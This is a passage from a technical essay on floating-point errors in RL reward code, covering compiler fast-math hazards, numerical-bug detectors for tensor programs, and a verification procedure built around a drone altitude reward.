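- *Accurate library functions.* IEEE 754 does not fix the accuracy of functions such as the sine. For the sine of 14,885,392,687, Monniaux got 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a Pentium 4's built-in instruction and 1.48 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a widely used library. An analyzer can safely assume that a sine lies between −1 and 1, but a bound on its rounding error has to come from the library that the program will actually use.
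- *Subnormal numbers.* Flush-to-zero can be on without the programmer's knowledge. Before version 13 of GCC, loading a shared library built with its fast-math option could switch on flush-to-zero for the thread that loaded it, so importing one Python package could change the arithmetic in another. Monniaux recommends deriving error bounds as if the setting were on.

### When the compiler deletes a NaN test

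Fast-math options let a compiler break the rules of floating-point arithmetic for speed. In GCC and Clang, `-ffast-math` also lets the compiler assume that no number is ever NaN or infinite. The C function below limits a score to at most 1 and gives a NaN the score 0:

```
float limit(float x) {
    if (x != x) return 0;      /* true only for NaN */
    return x > 1 ? 1 : x;
}
```

Fast-math lets the compiler assume that x is never NaN and therefore always equals itself, so it may delete the first line of the function body. Compiled literally, the next line would still return NaN when x is NaN, because its comparison is false. But Monniaux found that GCC's fast-math option replaced all four natural ways of writing a minimum with the same instruction, which returns 1 when x is NaN and the limit is 1. Intel's compiler did this by default. A function that gives NaN the lowest score in the source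 code can therefore give it the highest score when it runs. A sound analysis of the source would prove that the function returns 0 for NaN, but the proof would not apply to the compiled program.

The compiler may also delete calls to `isnan` and `isfinite` and turn the safe test `!(error <= tolerance)` into the unsafe `error > tolerance`. In GCC and Clang, adding `-fno-finite-math-only` after the fast-math option restores the NaN tests. Numba, which compiles numerical Python code, has its own fast-math option, `fastmath=True`. A programmer can also test for NaN in ordinary Python before calling the compiled code.

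### Where the input ranges end, so does the proof

The drone's formula becomes much safer if it subtracts before it squares. For two readings, the variance is the square of half their difference:

```
def reward(a, b):
    half = (a - b) / 2
    return 1 / (1 + half*half)
```

If both readings lie between 0 and 5,000 meters, `half` lies between −2,500 and 2,500 and the denominator between 1 and 6,250,001. The code can't overflow or divide by zero, and the reward can't exceed 1.

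Now consider what happens if the simulation becomes unstable and returns altitudes near 10¹² meters. At that size, neighboring binary32 numbers are 65,536 meters apart, so a drone can move 20 kilometers between two readings and still get a perfect score because the readings are identical.

As with the distance reward, the program has to enforce the range that the proof assumes:

```
def checked_reward(a, b):
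    if not (0 <= a <= 5000 and 0 <= b <= 5000):
        return INVALID
    return reward(a, b)
```

A NaN fails this test too. The test should come after any conversion to a lower precision, so that it checks the numbers the formula uses. The limits should come from the task, and one limit here might be the drone's maximum altitude.

### Detectors for tensor programs

A learned reward model, a neural network that scores answers or behavior, is a *tensor program*, meaning a graph of operations on arrays, usually written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. Researchers have built several tools that look for numerical defects in such graphs directly, without translating them to C.

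*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) introduced DEBAR, which analyzes TensorFlow graphs by tracking ranges of possible values. To save time, it uses one range for each block of array entries that go through the same operations. It also records linear relations between blocks. In the paper's example, a program creates rectangles with a left edge at c − s and a right edge at c + s, and later divides by their areas. Ranges alone don't record that both edges depend on the same c and s, so they allow some rectangles to have a negative width. DEBAR uses the linear relations to calculate that the width is 2s.

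On 48 real networks, DEBAR gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were genuine, though 202 of those came from a single network. It took 12 seconds on average. Removing the declared input ranges lowered the share of operations it classified correctly from 93.0% to 86.8%.

The DEBAR paper says that the tool misses no defects by design, but its definitions use real numbers, so this claim can fail when values are rounded. Suppose c can be 1 and s is at least 10⁻⁹. DEBAR's method gives a width of at least 2 × 10⁻⁹ and an area of at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which gives no grounds for a warning about the division. In binary32, however, 1 + 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹ both round to 1, so the width is 0 and the division returns infinity. Even with exact arithmetic, dividing 1 by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ would give 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which DEBAR doesn't report because it checks only for NaNs and infinities.

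*Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes GRIST, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program fail. GRIST picks a risky operation, such as a logarithm, and uses the framework's own gradients to find input changes that would push the operation toward failure. It found 78 bugs in 63 programs, 56 of them previously unknown, with no false alarms. In one program, the developers had tried to protect log(1 − x) by writing it as log(10⁻¹⁰ + 1 − x). The computer adds from left to right, and in binary32 10⁻¹⁰ + 1 rounds to 1, so the 10⁻¹⁰ was lost before the subtraction. Writing (1 − x) + 10⁻¹⁰ would have kept it.

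A later tool, RANUM, combines range analysis with a search for failing inputs, and suggests repairs. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its ranges as sound when inputs and weights stay within their declared limits. The paper gives the example of limiting an image network's weights to between −1 and 1, because trained weights typically fall there. Anyone who relied on such limits for a reward model would have to check that the trained weights stayed within them.

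RANUM's repairs and priorities suit ordinary networks better than rewards. It repairs a defect by clipping, for instance by keeping a logarithm's input above 10⁻³⁸. This prevents an infinity, but a reward of −log p could still reach 87. The team also judged that 13 of 53 defects needed no repair, in some cases because a randomly initialized denominator would almost never be close enough to zero to cause an error. If a smaller denominator raises the reward, optimization would make such values far more likely.

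*Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) uses small trained classifiers to steer the search. For each of 25 unstable functions, a classifier predicts from the current inputs whether raising or lowering them would trigger a failure. The classifiers are often wrong, but the tool runs the function to confirm each failure before reporting it. It can also detect wrong finite results by comparing a function's output with that of a more stable version. In one case, PyTorch's cosine similarity returned 0.84 instead of 0.91 because it raises any vector length below 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸.

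The table compares the four tools on the 79 known defects in GRIST's 63 programs.

| Tool | Method | Defects found | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBAR | Ranges and linear relations | 48 | Only in exact arithmetic, for eight operations |
| GRIST | Search guided by gradients | 78 | No |
| RANUM | Ranges, then a guided search | 79 | Its range analysis is, for declared inputs and weights |
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer (Sharmin and colleagues) | Search guided by classifiers | 79 | No |

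DEBAR's misses were mostly PyTorch programs, whose graphs it can't read. The other three tools had near-perfect scores but would probably do worse on new code. On 15 other projects from GitHub, Sharmin and colleagues' tool found 13 bugs, while GRIST and RANUM found 3 each. One of the 13 was in a tumor detector that missed tumors until the team changed how its weights were initialized, which is arguably a training problem rather than an arithmetic fault.

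These tools check the user's program but not the framework it runs on, which can have its own bugs. A tool described in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) triggered 175 NaN and inconsistency bugs in frameworks. Differences between frameworks were one of the causes, so a reward model needs to be retested when it is moved to another framework.

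### A procedure for a short reward function

For a hand-written formula such as the drone's original reward, a programmer could combine the tools in six steps.

1. *Isolate the arithmetic.* Put the formula in a function that takes numbers and returns a number, with no calls to the simulator. This step proves nothing, but it makes the rest possible. It costs little for a short formula and much more if the scoring is scattered through the simulation code.

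2. *Declare the input ranges and enforce them.* The test in `checked_reward` guarantees that the formula never receives an altitude outside 0 to 5,000 meters. It costs two comparisons per reading, plus the work of choosing limits that don't reject good behavior.

3. *Translate the function to C.* This takes minutes for three lines but can introduce errors, because similar operations behave differently in the two languages. In Python, `-1 % 360` is 359, while C's `fmod(-1, 360)` is −1. `round(2.5)` is 2 in Python and 3 in C. Python's whole numbers never overflow, while C's do.

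4. *Analyze the C code.* On the original formula, plain ranges put the variance anywhere between −25 million and 25 million, so Astrée would warn about a division by zero. The readings near 3,000 meters show that the warning is genuine. A programmer might silence it by replacing negative variances with 0, and Astrée could then prove that the reward stays between 0 and 1. Fluctuat would still report a large rounding error. A hand calculation allows the variance to be off by up to about 5 near 5,000 meters, which is enough to make the score meaningless. For the formula that subtracts first, the error in the reward is at most about 0.0000001. This step covers every input in the declared ranges. It costs a commercial license for Astrée, access to Fluctuat or its open-source relative FLDLib, and time to investigate warnings.

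5. *Test the translation against the original.* Gilot and colleagues faced the same problem when they rewrote 15 mathematical functions by hand for the Stainless verifier. They compared old and new versions on ten million random inputs spread across different magnitudes, and added zeros, infinities, NaNs and extra subnormal numbers. Such a test is cheap for a short formula, but it provides evidence rather than proof that the versions agree. If training runs on a CPU, the Python program can avoid the problem by calling the analyzed C function directly.

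6. *Run sanitizers on the full system.* Use the same hardware, number formats and compiler options as in training. This is the only step that exercises the simulator, the libraries and the conversions between them, but it covers only the states it reaches. The tests should include transposed arrays, a case that Sarkar's tests of GPU kernels did not really cover. The cost is mostly computing time, because some sanitizers slow a program down a hundredfold.

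### Would bounds and runtime checks be enough?

A simpler plan is to skip the analysis, clip the reward to a sensible range and reject non-finite values. For the drone, these checks take a few lines and rule out infinite rewards. Any reward code should have them, whether or not someone analyzes it.

They don't make the scores correct, though. For the readings near 3,000 meters, the finiteness test would catch the infinity and give the lowest score to a drone that had moved half a millimeter. The checks also miss a false maximum that lies within the bounds. Suppose the drone bobs between 4,801 and 4,803 meters:

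| Quantity | Exact | Binary32 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,801² | 23,049,601 | 23,049,600 |
| 4,803² | 23,068,809 | 23,068,808 |
| Average of the squares | 23,059,205 | 23,059,204 |
| Square of the average | 23,059,204 | 23,059,204 |
| Variance | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 1 |

Every value is finite and within its range, so no check reports an error. The drone can't score more than 1, but bobbing by 2 meters now earns the same score as hovering perfectly still. If the reward also includes a small bonus for saving energy and bobbing uses less, training will favor bobbing.

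Comparing values with more precise copies, as NSan does, can catch this fault without static analysis. The program can do this for the reward alone by computing it again in binary64 from the same readings. The square of any binary32 altitude in this range fits exactly in binary64, so the second score is right for both pairs of readings. Binary64 is much slower on many GPUs, but a few extra operations take little time compared with a physics step, so the program can make the comparison at every step and cover every state the optimizer visits.

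For short formulas in low precision, this comparison weakens the case for Astrée and Fluctuat more than clipping does. But it misses the same faults as NSan, such as a spike in 1/d, and it detects other faults only after the optimizer has reached them. By then, the remedy may be to change the reward and restart training. Static analysis is most worthwhile when a restart would be expensive or when many training runs will share the same reward code.
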